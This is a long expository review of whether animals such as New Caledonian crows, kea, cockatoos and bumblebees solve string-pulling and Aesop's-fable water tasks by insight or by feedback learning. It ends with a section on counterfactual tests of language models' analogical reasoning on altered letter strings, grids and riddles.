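For both changes the researchers reported p = 0.0625, just above the conventional limit of 0.05. This was the smallest value possible with four crows. If the board made no difference, each crow would be as likely to do better with it as worse, so the chance that all four would do worse is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or 1 in 16. The sample was too small for even a perfectly consistent result like this one to reach the limit. A fifth crow that also did worse would have lowered the p-value to 1 in 32, or about 0.031.

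A drop in efficiency does not rule out insight, because even a person with a perfect plan fumbles when they cannot see what their hands are doing. The kinds of error are more informative. When the crows looked down the hole before a pull-step, they bungled about 9% of attempts, compared with 63% when they did not look. Their most common error, about a third of the total, was to complete one pull-step and then stop. Clumsiness does not explain why they stopped, but the lack of visible progress could. A crow that had imagined the meat rising all the way to its feet would have had a reason to continue without seeing it move.

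### What the naive crows and the mirror add

Among the naive crows, Español pulled the string 188 times without ever stepping on it. Angel, the only naive crow to succeed, raised her pull-step ratio by about 13 percentage points with each successful trial. This gradual improvement looks like trial-and-error learning. Every experienced crow had a higher ratio than every naive one, which would happen by chance only 1 time in 35 if the groups did not differ.

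The mirror stood beside the board so that crows could watch the meat from the side. The two crows that succeeded with it had never pulled a string before, yet they were about as efficient as the experienced group and never stopped after a single pull-step. If crows can solve the task once they can see the meat again, that considerably supports the feedback hypothesis.

But the numbers are too small to show that the mirror helped. Two crows succeeded with it and one without it. If three of the eight crows would have succeeded with or without a mirror, chance alone would put at least two of them in the mirror group half the time. One successful crow, Slevin, had his back to the mirror on two of his six successful trials. He had also discovered an unusual technique by accident, when his bill slid along the string as he turned to look at the reflection. He went on to use this slide to raise the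 meat with a single pull-step. Taylor and colleagues called for a larger sample.

They also gave all 12 crows a choice between two strings, one holding meat and the other a small rock. The crows chose the meat about 90% of the time when the strings hung straight or slanted side by side. Accuracy fell when the strings crossed, so that the one starting above the meat led to the rock. Four crows with white strings were right on 44% of trials. Four others were right on 55%, even though their strings had different colours, which should have made the right one easy to trace. The remaining four, with patterned strings, were right on only 33% because they preferred the string above the meat. All the crows were competent string pullers by then, so their skill at raising food evidently did not depend on knowing which string held it.

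### Coiled strings, broken strings and strings that run upside down

In 2012 Taylor, Knaebe and Gray removed the feedback more completely. They laid the string on a table in loose curves, so that the first several pulls took up slack without moving the meat. Some naive crows tugged the string, but only one kept pulling, as Milius reported in *Science News*. The crows could also choose between a whole string and one with a visible ten-centimetre gap, according to the Royal Society's *Crows do not plan their clever tricks* (2012). They showed no significant preference, and the one persistent crow pulled the broken string as readily as the whole one.

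Audet (2016) wrote that most researchers accepted the feedback hypothesis, but it does not fit every bird. Jacobs describes a similar coiled-string test in which two New Caledonian crows and three apes chose the connected string more often than chance. Most of the crows and their relatives chose at random, but they abandoned the disconnected string more often than the connected one. They seemed to anticipate whether further pulling would bring food, although they may just have noticed the loose end of the disconnected string.

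Jacobs also mentions reports from Swedish ice fishers that crows and ravens haul up their lines and steal the fish. The birds can hardly see a fish approaching in dark winter water, but its weight on the line gives them another kind of feedback. Nobody knows how much practice these birds had.

Wakonig, Auersperg and O'Hara (2021), in *String-pulling in the Goffin's cockatoo*, tested whether the birds relied on how heavy a string felt. Seven of their 12 cockatoos had raised a single hanging string on the first attempt. In a later test, the birds stood on top of a box and pulled strings up through two holes. One string led to a container with a nut, but part of it lay coiled on the floor, so the first pulls felt light. The other was shorter and had an empty container hanging from it, so it felt heavy at once. Six of nine cockatoos chose the nut more often than expected by chance.

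That result makes reliance on weight unlikely, but the birds may have followed a simple visual rule of using the hole above the baited container. The conflict item used crossed strings, so that this rule led to the wrong string. Before climbing onto the box, the cockatoos could see that the strings crossed, but once on top they could see only the containers. All seven birds that attempted this version pulled the wrong string significantly more often than the right one, and they did not improve over 12 sessions. Their training may have encouraged the mistake, since they had practised choosing by what they saw through the holes.

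Heinrich and Bugnyar had devised another transfer test, in which the string ran up over a higher support and back down, so that the raven had to pull down to raise the meat. The five ravens that had learned ordinary string pulling solved it, but inexperienced ravens did not. Heinrich and Bugnyar inferred that the experienced birds understood something about how the string worked, since they had to reverse the movement they had learned. Green-winged macaws later failed a similar test whether or not they had pulled strings before.

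Both studies took the failures as evidence that feedback is not enough, because the food rose when an inexperienced bird pulled. But a bird reaching up to pull a string down is looking up and may never see the food move. Taylor and colleagues add that the experienced ravens could already coordinate pulling and stepping, so they were free to watch the meat. The pull-down test therefore fits the feedback hypothesis better than it first appears to, though it does not rule out Heinrich and Bugnyar's interpretation.

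### Bumblebees learn it too

Bumblebees can learn to pull strings through feedback and practice. In *Associative Mechanisms Allow for Social Learning and Cultural Transmission of String Pulling*, Alem, Perry and colleagues (2016) put blue artificial flowers containing sugar water under a low transparent table, with a string sticking out from each. None of 291 untrained bees got a flower out in their first five minutes. The researchers trained 40 bees by moving the flowers further under the table in steps, and 23 of them learned to pull the string. Two untrained bees succeeded at a second attempt, after moving the string by accident while reaching for the flower.

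Watching also helped. Of 25 bees that watched from behind a transparent wall as a trained bee pulled strings, 15 succeeded on their next attempt. Alem and colleagues then tested 27 other observers with a coiled string, and none succeeded. Apparently, the observers had learned where to go but had to work out for themselves how to pull the string, using the flower's movement as feedback.

Three of eight highly practised bees pulled in the coiled string even though the first tugs had no visible effect. Feedback may therefore be necessary for learning the skill but not for using it once it is a habit. Success with a coiled string is thus weaker evidence that an experienced crow or parrot imagined the outcome, because practice alone can keep a bee pulling without visible progress.

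*Does bumblebee preference of continuous over interrupted strings in string-pulling tasks indicate means-end comprehension?* (2024) tested whether bees distinguish connected strings from broken ones. The bees preferred the connected string only after they had experience of pulling, and the preference extended to strings of a new colour. The researchers concluded that the bees were matching images, choosing the arrangement that looked like the one that had been rewarded. On that account, success with a broken string and a new colour is stimulus generalisation. The same account offers a simple explanation for the birds that pass broken-string tests after training, but it less easily explains the apes that solved broken strings and then failed with the covered ones.

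### The kea

Kea, the mountain parrots of New Zealand, are among the best string pullers known. Bastos, Wood and Taylor (2021), in *Kea (Nestor notabilis) fail a loose-string connectivity task*, used them to test insight and feedback together. They had noticed that every bird that had successfully chosen an intact loose string over a broken one had already pulled up hanging strings. Perhaps seeing food rise on a string teaches a bird to pay attention to what is at the far end.

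Seven kea with no experience of strings looked at two loose strings for 20 seconds, then chose one. Each string had a token at its far end that they could exchange for food, but one string had a ten-centimetre gap. The kea then had two sets of ten trials with a single hanging string before they chose between the loose strings again. One bird could not pull up the hanging string because his upper bill was missing, so six took part in the second choice test.

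| | Before experience of feedback | After experience of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first choices | 67 of 140 (48%) | 64 of 120 (53%) |
| Range for individual birds, out of 20 | 7 to 12 | 9 to 13 |
| Switched after a wrong first choice | 32 of 73 (44%) | 27 of 56 (48%) |
| Switched after a right first choice | 9 of 67 (13%) | 1 of 64 (2%) |

The first round counts against insight, because the kea had time to study both strings, and a bird able to imagine the effect of pulling would have seen that the broken one was useless. The second round counts against the idea that feedback is all a bird needs. These kea had handled the hanging string as skilfully as the New Caledonian crows, stepping on the string or securing it in another way after 89% of their pulls. They still chose at random, even though they had the experience that was supposed to make the difference.

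The evidence still allows a narrower form of the feedback hypothesis, which explains why a bird keeps pulling once it has started but does not by itself predict that the bird will choose well between two strings before touching either. The last two rows of the table fit this version. After pulling, the kea were much more likely to give up the broken string than the whole one, and with more practice they almost never gave up the whole one.

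The failure may also reflect something particular to kea and string. The birds often chewed the strings after a wrong choice, so a mistake still gave them something to play with. Twenty trials are also few for learning the task, and chimpanzees needed far more on average with uncovered broken strings. A bird with insight, however, should not need to learn it. In an earlier experiment with wooden boards, two of five kea chose the connected board over the unconnected one on the first trial, and one of the two was right on all of its first ten trials. Bastos and colleagues suggest that what a bird knows about connection may depend on the material and the setting.

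### Crows that plan with tools

New Caledonian crows do much better at keeping a problem in mind when it involves tools. Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019), in *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, gave them tasks that required using one tool to get another, and the second to get food. The researchers placed each stage out of sight of the others, so a crow choosing where to take the first tool could see neither the second tool nor the food. It also had to avoid distractors, such as an apparatus holding a tool that would not work. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (2020) describes the crows as planning up to three steps ahead and calls this the first conclusive evidence that birds can mentally represent tool problems.

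Perceptual-motor feedback cannot explain these choices, because nothing desirable comes visibly closer when a crow carries a tool to the right place. The chained model of Enquist and colleagues does better, since each tool could have acquired value during training. But when the places to use a tool are out of sight, the crow must also remember what each place contains to know where to take it. An associative model could include such memories, so the result is stronger evidence that crows represent absent things than that they understand why a tool works.

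Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, added a delay. The crows saw a baited apparatus, chose among five objects five minutes later, and got access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. They chose the tool that suited the apparatus they had seen. A general preference for useful tools would not explain this match, though it could explain many of the ravens' choices in Lind's simulations.

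Taylor compares these successes with the same species' failures with string and warns against judging a bird's imagination from one material. String is man-made, whereas New Caledonian crows use stick tools in the wild. The tests also differ in training. Crows in tool experiments usually learn how each part works before they have to combine the parts, but the crows in the 2012 experiment had no such preparation for the coiled string. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by teaching crows to pull straight strings and then making a coiled string one stage of a tool problem. If crows that plan the other stages still pull whole and broken strings at random, lack of preparation doesn't explain the failures.

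## Present from the first trial or learned during the test? The water-displacement experiments

In Aesop's fable, a thirsty crow drops stones into a pitcher until the water rises high enough to drink. In 2009 Christopher Bird and Nathan Emery gave four rooks a laboratory version, with ten stones near a transparent tube of water in which a worm floated out of reach. All four dropped in stones until they could reach the worm.

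The rooks had already learned to drop stones in an earlier experiment, where dropping a stone down a tube released food from a platform. New Caledonian crows without such training dropped no stones. Later experimenters therefore trained their birds first and tested the narrower question of whether a bird, given two kinds of object or two tubes, picks the one that will raise the food.

A bird that already understands how objects displace water should choose correctly before it has seen any result, while one that learns from results should start near chance and improve. The water task suits this comparison because experimenters can record each object the bird drops, and the food either moves closer after each drop or stays where it is.

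### What the birds passed and failed

The basic test offers a choice between a tube of water and a tube of sand or sawdust, where stones raise only the water. Other versions use one tube of water and two kinds of object. Sinking blocks raise the water, while floating ones hardly affect it. Solid cubes raise it more than wire frames of the same size and weight, because water flows through the frames. The tubes can also differ in width. An object raises the water further in a narrow tube, but that does not help if the narrow tube starts with too little water.

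In the U-tube task, the food floats in a tube too narrow for stones, between two wider tubes with different coloured marks. A hidden pipe connects one of the wider tubes to the narrow one, so stones dropped into that wider tube raise the food even though the tubes look separate.

Two studies published in 2014 tested New Caledonian crows on all six choices: Jelbert, Taylor and colleagues' *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement* and Logan, Jelbert and colleagues' *Modifications to the Aesop's Fable Paradigm Change New Caledonian Crow Performances*. The table compares these crows with Bird and Emery's rooks and with the Eurasian jays that Lucy Cheke, Bird and Nicola Clayton tested in 2011. A bird passed if it chose the better option significantly more often than chance over the whole test, usually 20 trials.

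| Better option, worse option | Rooks | Jays | Crows, Jelbert and colleagues | Crows, Logan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water, sand or sawdust | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 | 5 of 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Sinking, floating | – | 2 of 2 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Solid, hollow | – | – | 5 of 5 | 6 of 6 |
| Narrow tube, wide tube | – | – | 0 of 5 | 4 of 6 |
| Wide tube with high water, narrow tube with low water | – | – | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
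| U-tube with hidden pipe, separate tube | – | None | 0 of 4 | 1 of 5 |

The two jays that failed the first task had shown no interest in it. But not all members of the crow family succeed. The two birds in *Western scrub-jays do not appear to attend to functionality in Aesop’s Fable* showed no reliable learning.

The crows' results with narrow and wide tubes depended on how many objects they had. Jelbert and colleagues gave their crows twelve blocks, enough to get the food from either tube, though it took about seven drops in the wide tube and two in the narrow one. Logan and colleagues gave theirs only four objects, so only the narrow tube worked, and most of the crows learned to use it. Three of these crows then switched to the wide tube when the narrow one held too little water, so a simple preference for narrow tubes does not explain their choices.

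A crow can also start badly and still pass a test of 20 trials. On their first trial with unequal water levels, all four of Jelbert's crows dropped at least three blocks into the narrow tube, where no number of blocks could bring the food within reach. They passed because they soon stopped dropping blocks into that tube.

### Controls with arbitrary cues

If the birds were only learning which object or tube went with food, they should also have learned cues that had nothing to do with water. After their crows passed the water tasks in 2011, Taylor and colleagues hid food beside the same kinds of tube and stone that had brought rewards. The crows did not learn to search there in 20 trials. Cheke's jays also did not learn to drop stones into a tube of one colour when the experimenter handed over food after a set number of drops. Jelbert and colleagues took such results as evidence that these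 birds use causal information more readily than arbitrary information.

These controls removed the causal connection, but they also removed the food's gradual approach. Cheke restored this movement in an L-shaped tube, where a hidden experimenter pushed the food closer after each stone, and one of two jays learned the task. *How Do Children Solve Aesop's Fable?* (Cheke, Loissel and Clayton, 2012) reports the conclusion from the jay experiments that the birds learned how their actions moved the food, and that signs of a possible mechanism helped this learning while signs of an impossible one hindered it.

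The main evidence for the second half of that conclusion is the U-tube task, where the food does move and nearly every bird fails. Jelbert and colleagues suggested that the crows expected stones to affect only the tube they fell into, and that this expectation hindered them. They also gave a possible explanation that credits the birds with less understanding, which is that a bird has trouble watching one tube while it drops stones into another.

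Logan and colleagues moved the two options further apart and gave each wide tube its own baited narrow tube. One crow, Kitty, then passed. When the experimenters removed the coloured marks and exposed the pipe, all five crows, including Kitty, chose at random. Kitty had apparently learned the colour, an arbitrary cue, and then made no use of a visible causal one. She is only one bird, but her results are the reverse of what the causal account predicts.

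### How little a first trial holds

A crow's first choice, made before any feedback, provides very little data. If six birds choose at random between two options, the probability that all six are right is 1/64, and the probability that at least five are right is 7/64, or about 11%. All six must therefore choose correctly for the result to reach the conventional 5% significance level.

If each bird had a 75% chance of making a correct first choice, all six would do so only 18% of the time, so the experiment would usually miss a real preference. With 23 birds, 16 correct first choices would be enough to detect the preference, and the birds would make at least that many about 80% of the time. None of the studies in the table had more than eight birds.

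Logan and colleagues dealt with this by pooling first choices from three tasks. The crows chose water, sinking objects or solid objects 15 of 17 times (p = 0.002). However, the same birds supplied several of the 17 choices. The result also depended heavily on the solid-object task, where no crow made a mistake before the eighth trial, so all six first choices were correct. In the other two tasks, 9 of 11 first choices were correct, which gives p = 0.065 by the same test. In the width tasks and in the U-tube tasks, the crows' first choices were correct 5 times out of 10.

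Many reports also count everything a bird does during its first trial, which may include several drops, though only the first drop comes before any feedback. Cheke and colleagues found that eight-year-old children did better than chance on their first trial with the U-tube. Nobody can tell by looking which coloured tube has the hidden pipe, so the children must have learned this during the trial. They needed about seven stones to raise the token, which gave them time to try both tubes.

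### Learning one drop at a time

The usual analysis adds up a bird's choices across the test and compares the total with chance. A bird could get 10 of its first 20 drops right, then 18 of each of the next two sets of 20. Its total of 46 out of 60 would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 tests, even though the bird began with no preference.

Ghirlanda and Lind (2017), in *'Aesop's fable' experiments demonstrate trial-and-error learning in birds, but no causal understanding*, re-examined 23,928 choices by 36 birds, estimating initial preference and later improvement separately. They found strong evidence of trial-and-error learning in many tasks and an initial preference in only a few. Crows, jays and grackles tended to favour sinking and other effective objects from the first trial. Results with water and sand were mixed, with New Caledonian crows favouring water at first in two of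 three experiments. Ghirlanda and Lind concluded that the experiments had not yet produced evidence of causal understanding, since earlier training or inherited tendencies could explain the initial preferences.

Hennefield, Hwang and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-analytic techniques reveal that corvid causal reasoning in the Aesop’s Fable paradigm*, combined five studies of rooks, jays and crows, in which 22 birds had chosen between tubes of water and sand. They analysed each object a bird dropped separately, because the bird could learn something from every drop. Co-author Daniel Povinelli had long argued that animals do not reason about unobservable causes.

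They worked with odds, here the probability of choosing water divided by the probability of choosing sand. Odds of 1 mean no preference. The average bird started with odds of 0.53, and the odds rose 1.04-fold with each drop. After n drops they are therefore:

odds = 0.53 × 1.04ⁿ

Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability.

| Drops so far | Odds of choosing water | Probability of choosing water |
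|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 35% |
| 16 | 0.99 | 50% |
| 30 | 1.72 | 63% |
| 60 | 5.58 | 85% |

Birds typically made about three drops per trial, so the average bird took around five trials to reach even odds of choosing water. The starting preference for sand was not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the initial odds of choosing water ran from 0.27 to 1.07. The upper end is a 52% chance, so these birds almost certainly did not begin with a strong average preference for water. Individuals varied a good deal around the curve. One of Logan's crows made only three errors in the whole task, all within its first six trials.

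Hennefield and colleagues also looked at what birds did immediately after each kind of drop. After dropping a stone into water, they chose water again 83% of the time (odds of 5.0). After dropping one into sand, they chose water next 40% of the time (odds of 0.67). The researchers concluded that the birds learned from seeing the food rise and learned nothing from the sand. They found this hard to reconcile with reasoning about volume or displacement, since a bird that reasoned this way should have been able to learn from a failure too.

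That inference is weaker than the one from the learning curve. A bird that tends to stay at one tube for several drops would produce some of the same pattern, and after a drop into sand, the birds did choose sand again more often than not. Drops into water also became more common later in the test, when the birds had learned more, so the odds of 5.0 may reflect everything a bird had learned by then as well as the effect of its latest drop.

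The birds strongly preferred solid objects to hollow ones from the start, with odds of 57 to 1 (a probability of about 98%), and this preference did not increase significantly. With sinking and floating objects, the starting odds were 1.23 to 1, but the confidence interval, from 0.17 to 9.18, was too wide to show whether the birds had an initial preference. They improved at about the same rate as with water and sand.

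Finally, the researchers tested whether birds did better on later tasks, as they should if they had grasped a principle that all the tasks share. The researchers found no significant effect and concluded that the birds treated each task as a new problem. The numbers are a reason not to rely heavily on this result.

In Jelbert's and Logan's studies, the U-tube came at or near the end, so the later tasks were also harder. When the analysis left out the tasks that most birds failed, the odds of a correct choice rose 1.43-fold with each successive task (p = 0.06, confidence interval 0.99 to 2.08). The data are compatible with either no transfer or a fair amount of it.

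### Preferences that birds bring to the test

Training with stones could make a bird prefer whatever most resembles a stone, which in these experiments is usually the object that works. Logan and colleagues tested for this bias by giving crows solid and hollow objects of equal weight to drop onto a platform that responded only to weight. Both kinds worked equally well, yet 95% of the objects the crows dropped were solid. Three of the birds had never used a water tube. The same crows had shown no preference when they only had to approach the objects to find food, so the bias was in which objects they picked up and dropped.

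Miller, Jelbert and colleagues (2016), in *Performance in Object-Choice Aesop’s Fable Tasks Are Influenced by Object Biases*, tried to reverse the bias. They first let five crows drop objects into an empty tube and rewarded every drop. The crows chose a sinking object before a floating one on 29 of 30 trials, and a solid object before a hollow one on 29 of 30 other trials. The experimenters then rewarded only floating or hollow objects until the crows preferred those, and then gave them the water tube. The table shows the percentage of drops that were correct, with the crows from the two 2014 studies for comparison.

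| Correct object and group | Trial 1 | Trials 1–5 | Trials 1–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinking, retrained crows | 24% | 31% | 53% |
| Sinking, earlier crows | 63% | 71% | 85% |
| Solid, retrained crows | 47% | 52% | 69% |
| Solid, earlier crows | 100% | 95% | 92% |

The earlier crows started perfectly with solid objects, but this now looks like the result of a preference they already had. By contrast, children who had learned to prefer floating objects chose sinking ones for the water tube from the first trial. The retrained crows recovered, and over 30 trials they dropped significantly more of the correct objects in both tasks.

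To find out what the crows learned as they recovered, Miller and colleagues separated an object's effect on water from its history of reward. Four crows dropped new sinking objects into a leaking tube, where the water never rose and they got no food. They also dropped new floating objects into a tube that the experimenter visibly topped up through a syringe, and they got food. When the crows were given both kinds of object and an ordinary tube of water, they dropped floating objects 49 times and sinking ones 3 times on the first trial.

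The four crows had only 16 floating objects between them, so they must have fished many out and dropped them in again, and those 49 drops can't be counted as 49 separate decisions. The result still clearly points towards reward history. Miller and colleagues point out that the crows might have understood a little about sinking but been unable to resist an object that had just brought them a reward so often.

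Object bias cannot explain how crows choose between water and sand, because they have only one kind of stone in that task. The task is the best evidence that crows can find the effective option without a helpful bias, and their learning is also easiest to see there.

### Children who succeed without feedback

Children can succeed without feedback. In *Young children do not require perceptual-motor feedback to solve Aesop’s Fable tasks*, Miller, Jelbert and colleagues (2017) had 55 children choose one tube, already fitted with its set of objects. The experimenter turned the tube so that the child could not see the water, and the child released all the objects at once. The child therefore made only one choice per trial and could not watch the food rise and then switch tubes.

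| Correct choice | Ages 5–7, right on trial 1 | Ages 8–9, right on trial 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Large object over small | 76% | 95% |
| Small objects over one too large for the tube | 29% | 48% |
| Sinking over floating | 56% | 90% |
| Solid over hollow | 53% | 86% |
| Narrow tube over wide | 38% | 62% |
| High water over low | 79% | 81% |

The older children did significantly better than chance on four of the six choices, and the younger ones on two. Younger children mostly chose the large object even when it could not fit into the tube (second row), so a liking for large things may explain their success when it did fit (first row). The older children's success with sinking and solid objects is harder to explain this way. But even they did not reliably choose the narrow tube, the better option, which some of Logan's crows had learned to choose.

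Over five trials, the younger children learned three of the four choices they had failed at first. Their only feedback was whether they could reach the token at the end, so children can learn the task without seeing the water rise, but this does not show that crows can. Miller and colleagues designed the apparatus so that experimenters could also use it with animals.

Success on the first trial does not rule out past learning in children either, since an eight-year-old has years of experience with baths and full glasses. Loissel, Cheke and Clayton (2018), in *Exploring the relative contributions of reward-history and functionality information to children’s acquisition*, therefore tested 184 children with containers that leaked or that the experimenter topped up, much as Miller had done with crows. The children then chose objects for a new, ordinary container. Four-year-olds chose no better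 than at random. From about the age of seven, children's choices depended more on what an object did to the water than on whether it had earned a reward. However, only 38% of children aged ten and over chose almost entirely by function.

The crows did far worse than the children, but their version of the test was harder. Each child had used each kind of object in a single trial, while each crow had completed 15 rewarded trials with the floating objects. A fair comparison would give the children and the crows the same amount of misleading experience.

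### The double bind

These experiments make causal understanding hard to demonstrate. A critic can attribute a correct choice on the first trial to a bias the bird already had, such as the crows' preference for solid objects, and a correct choice that appears only later to trial-and-error learning. Hennefield and colleagues call this a methodological catch-22. Ghirlanda and Lind accept the first objection, and dvm360's *Aesop's fable experiments shed light on how birds learn* quotes their warning that an initial preference for the effective option "does not, by itself, prove causal understanding".

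As Loissel and colleagues observe, a wrong first choice shows only that the subject does not yet understand the problem. A person who had never seen water might need a few drops to discover what it does, and could then reason well about it. Some researchers therefore treat the speed of learning as evidence of understanding. Crows pass several water tasks within 20 trials but typically need over 100 to master a trap tube.

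Hennefield and colleagues answer that nobody has specified how fast learning must be before it counts as reasoning, and that evolution prepares animals to learn some things quickly. Comparing the number of trials with the trap tube also exaggerates how quickly birds learn the water task, because a trap-tube trial ends with one result, while a water trial gives a bird about three. Twenty water trials therefore give around 60 results, which makes the learning speeds in the two tasks much closer.

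Hennefield and colleagues doubt that further control conditions can settle the question until researchers state precisely what each kind of learning predicts. Ghirlanda and Lind are more hopeful about improving the experiments. One option is to use pairs of tasks with opposite answers, like those in the two-trap tube. A crow with the children's apparatus would need to choose the narrow tube when the water levels are equal and the wide one when the narrow tube is nearly empty, on its first attempt at each task and without seeing the water move. Three of Logan's crows made that switch over 20 trials, but the group's first choices were no better than chance.

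## Do language models still succeed when familiar problems are altered?

After three New Caledonian crows had mastered the trap tube, Taylor and his colleagues gave them a trap-table, which looked different but also had a trap the food could fall into. Researchers test language models in a similar way by altering a familiar problem, for example by shuffling the alphabet or removing the trick from a riddle, and checking whether the model still succeeds. In a counterfactual task, they change one rule or convention so that the familiar answer is wrong.

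Because the training text may contain many similar problems, researchers look for alterations that hardly anyone is likely to have written down.

### The dispute over letter strings

The longest argument of this kind concerns letter-string analogies, which Douglas Hofstadter devised to study analogy in a simple setting. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m. Webb, Holyoak and Lu included such problems in their 2023 tests of GPT-3, and on most types it scored higher than the 57 students did on average. But ordinary text contains many letters in alphabetical order, so GPT-3 might have produced the m without working out that the last letter moves on by one.

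Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, therefore shuffled the alphabet and also made some problems harder by using steps of two letters instead of one. The table shows an ordinary problem and two altered ones. In the shuffled alphabet, k is followed by w b f z t, and q is followed by a h v g m.

| Version | Example | Problem | Answer by the rule | Answer from the ordinary alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
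| Original | a b c d → a b c e | i j k l → ? | i j k m | i j k m |
| Shuffled, one step | q a h v → q a h g | k w b f → ? | k w b z | k w b g |
| Shuffled, two steps | q a h v → q a h m | k w b f → ? | k w b t | k w b h |

The altered problems are conflict items, and GPT-3 did worse on them.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger version with three GPT models and 263 people. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models' scores fell sharply when the alphabet was altered, especially with symbols. The human advantage was much smaller on harder problems with an added complication, such as a reversed sequence,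 where people scored 36% and GPT-4 27%.

*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar decline in Meta's Llama-3.1 70B, whose accuracy fell as the alphabet departed further from its usual order. This looks like stimulus generalisation, in which performance weakens as the test becomes less like what the model has seen. However, when only two letters are moved, most letters keep their usual neighbours, so a solver that ignored the new order would still often be right.

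In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) offered another explanation. Solving these problems requires finding how far apart letters are in an unfamiliar list, and language models were known to count badly. GPT-4 might therefore have identified the analogy but miscounted the letters. They tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short programs. Without being prompted to, it used programs to look up each letter's position. For the last problem in the table, it found that the example changed positions 12, 13, 14, 15 to 12, 13, 14, 17, and correctly answered k w b t.

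In the published version, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) report that GPT-4 scored 21.7% without code and about as well as people when it could use code. The system with code scored 22.5% when told not to use it, so the improvement did not come from some other difference in the set-up. Writing out its working also helped GPT-4, but less. Training on the published problems is unlikely to explain the improvement, since the system with code did equally well with a freshly shuffled alphabet.

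Difficulty with counting explains failures on problems with steps of two better than on those with steps of one. To find the letter after f, a solver only has to locate f in the printed alphabet and copy the next letter. Lewis and Mitchell had found that the models could usually name the next or previous letter. But a solver must also recognise how far the letter moved in the example, and GPT-4 identified the interval between two letters only 10.8% of the time.

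A defender of approximate retrieval can also argue that the code turned a strange problem into a familiar one, since the training text probably contains many sequences similar to one whose last number goes up by two. Webb and colleagues accept that this happened but reply that people also solve problems by translating them into something they know. GPT-4 also had to choose the translation. Their result is good evidence that a model can fail with letters even when it can handle the relation, but it does not show how GPT-4 handled the relation once it had the numbers.

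### Moving the blank

Another of Lewis and Mitchell's tests is harder to explain by counting. They altered the digit grids on which GPT-3 had done so well in 2023. The missing entry had always been at the bottom right, but they moved it to a random place in some grids and replaced the digits with symbols in others.

| | Original grids | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
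| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

GPT-4 could say where the blank was in nine grids out of nine, so it had not simply misread the layout. Moving the blank leaves the rules of the grid unchanged and adds no obvious need to count. But it changes the form of the task, because when the blank comes last, a model only has to continue the text. GPT-4's high score on the original grids therefore depended on the blank's position, which gave it an advantage the test was not meant to provide. Changing the symbols barely affected its score, which is evidence against the idea that it had memorised particular runs of digits.

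de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, repeated the 2023 tests with Mixtral-8x7B, a model whose weights anyone can download, and confirmed the reported effects on the digit grids. They used the original materials, so the replication shows that the successes were not peculiar to GPT-3, but does not tell us how either model would cope with a moved blank.

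Lewis and Mitchell did not test reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Mitchell's group later tried a similar alteration on one of these models, using the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each ARC task shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, which the solver must identify and apply to a new grid. Models usually receive the grids as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. The digits are arbitrary, so *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with symbols such as & and @.

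OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 77% and 81% in two runs with digits, and 63% and 67% with symbols. The gap of about 14 points suggests that part of its score depended on the usual digit format, perhaps because its training included many ARC tasks in that form. Symbols might also be harder for it to read. But memorized digit patterns alone could hardly explain how it solved about two-thirds of the tasks with symbols.

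### Unfamiliar rules, unlikely answers and irrelevant facts

The term "counterfactual task" comes from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), in which Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave models eleven kinds of task under both the usual rules and altered ones. For example, 25 + 36 is 61 in ordinary base-ten arithmetic but 62 in base nine, where a column carries at nine instead of ten. The models kept some ability under the altered rules but did consistently worse. Wu and colleagues also asked simpler questions to check that a model had understood the new rule. Lewis and Mitchell borrowed this precaution when they asked for neighbouring letters.

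In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and his colleagues kept the rule the same and varied how likely the answer was, as they did in their later shift-cipher experiments. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden sentence was likely to occur in English, and 13% of the time when it was unlikely. For the reasoning model o1, accuracy ranged from 92% for the most likely answers to 47% for the least likely.

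For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned school mathematics questions into templates and generated many versions with new names and numbers. Scores varied from version to version and were usually lower than on the original questions. The researchers also tested questions with an added clause that sounded relevant but was not. One question about how many kiwis a man had picked over three days included the detail that five of them were smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five. Irrelevant clauses reduced scores by up to 65%.

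Subtracting the small kiwis is a revealing mistake, because school questions rarely include a number that the solver should ignore. But these experiments tested models from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about systems that now do research mathematics. More recent studies have altered other kinds of problems in similar ways.

### Riddles without a trick

In a familiar riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The usual explanation is that Friday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second "Friday" to "Monday", so the only explanation needed is that Monday comes three days after Friday. They made 30 pairs of original and altered riddles and gave them to 100 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

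| | Real riddles | Riddles with the trick removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

In 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles, the models invented a clever reading when the plain one was enough, which is the kind of mistake a shortcut would produce.

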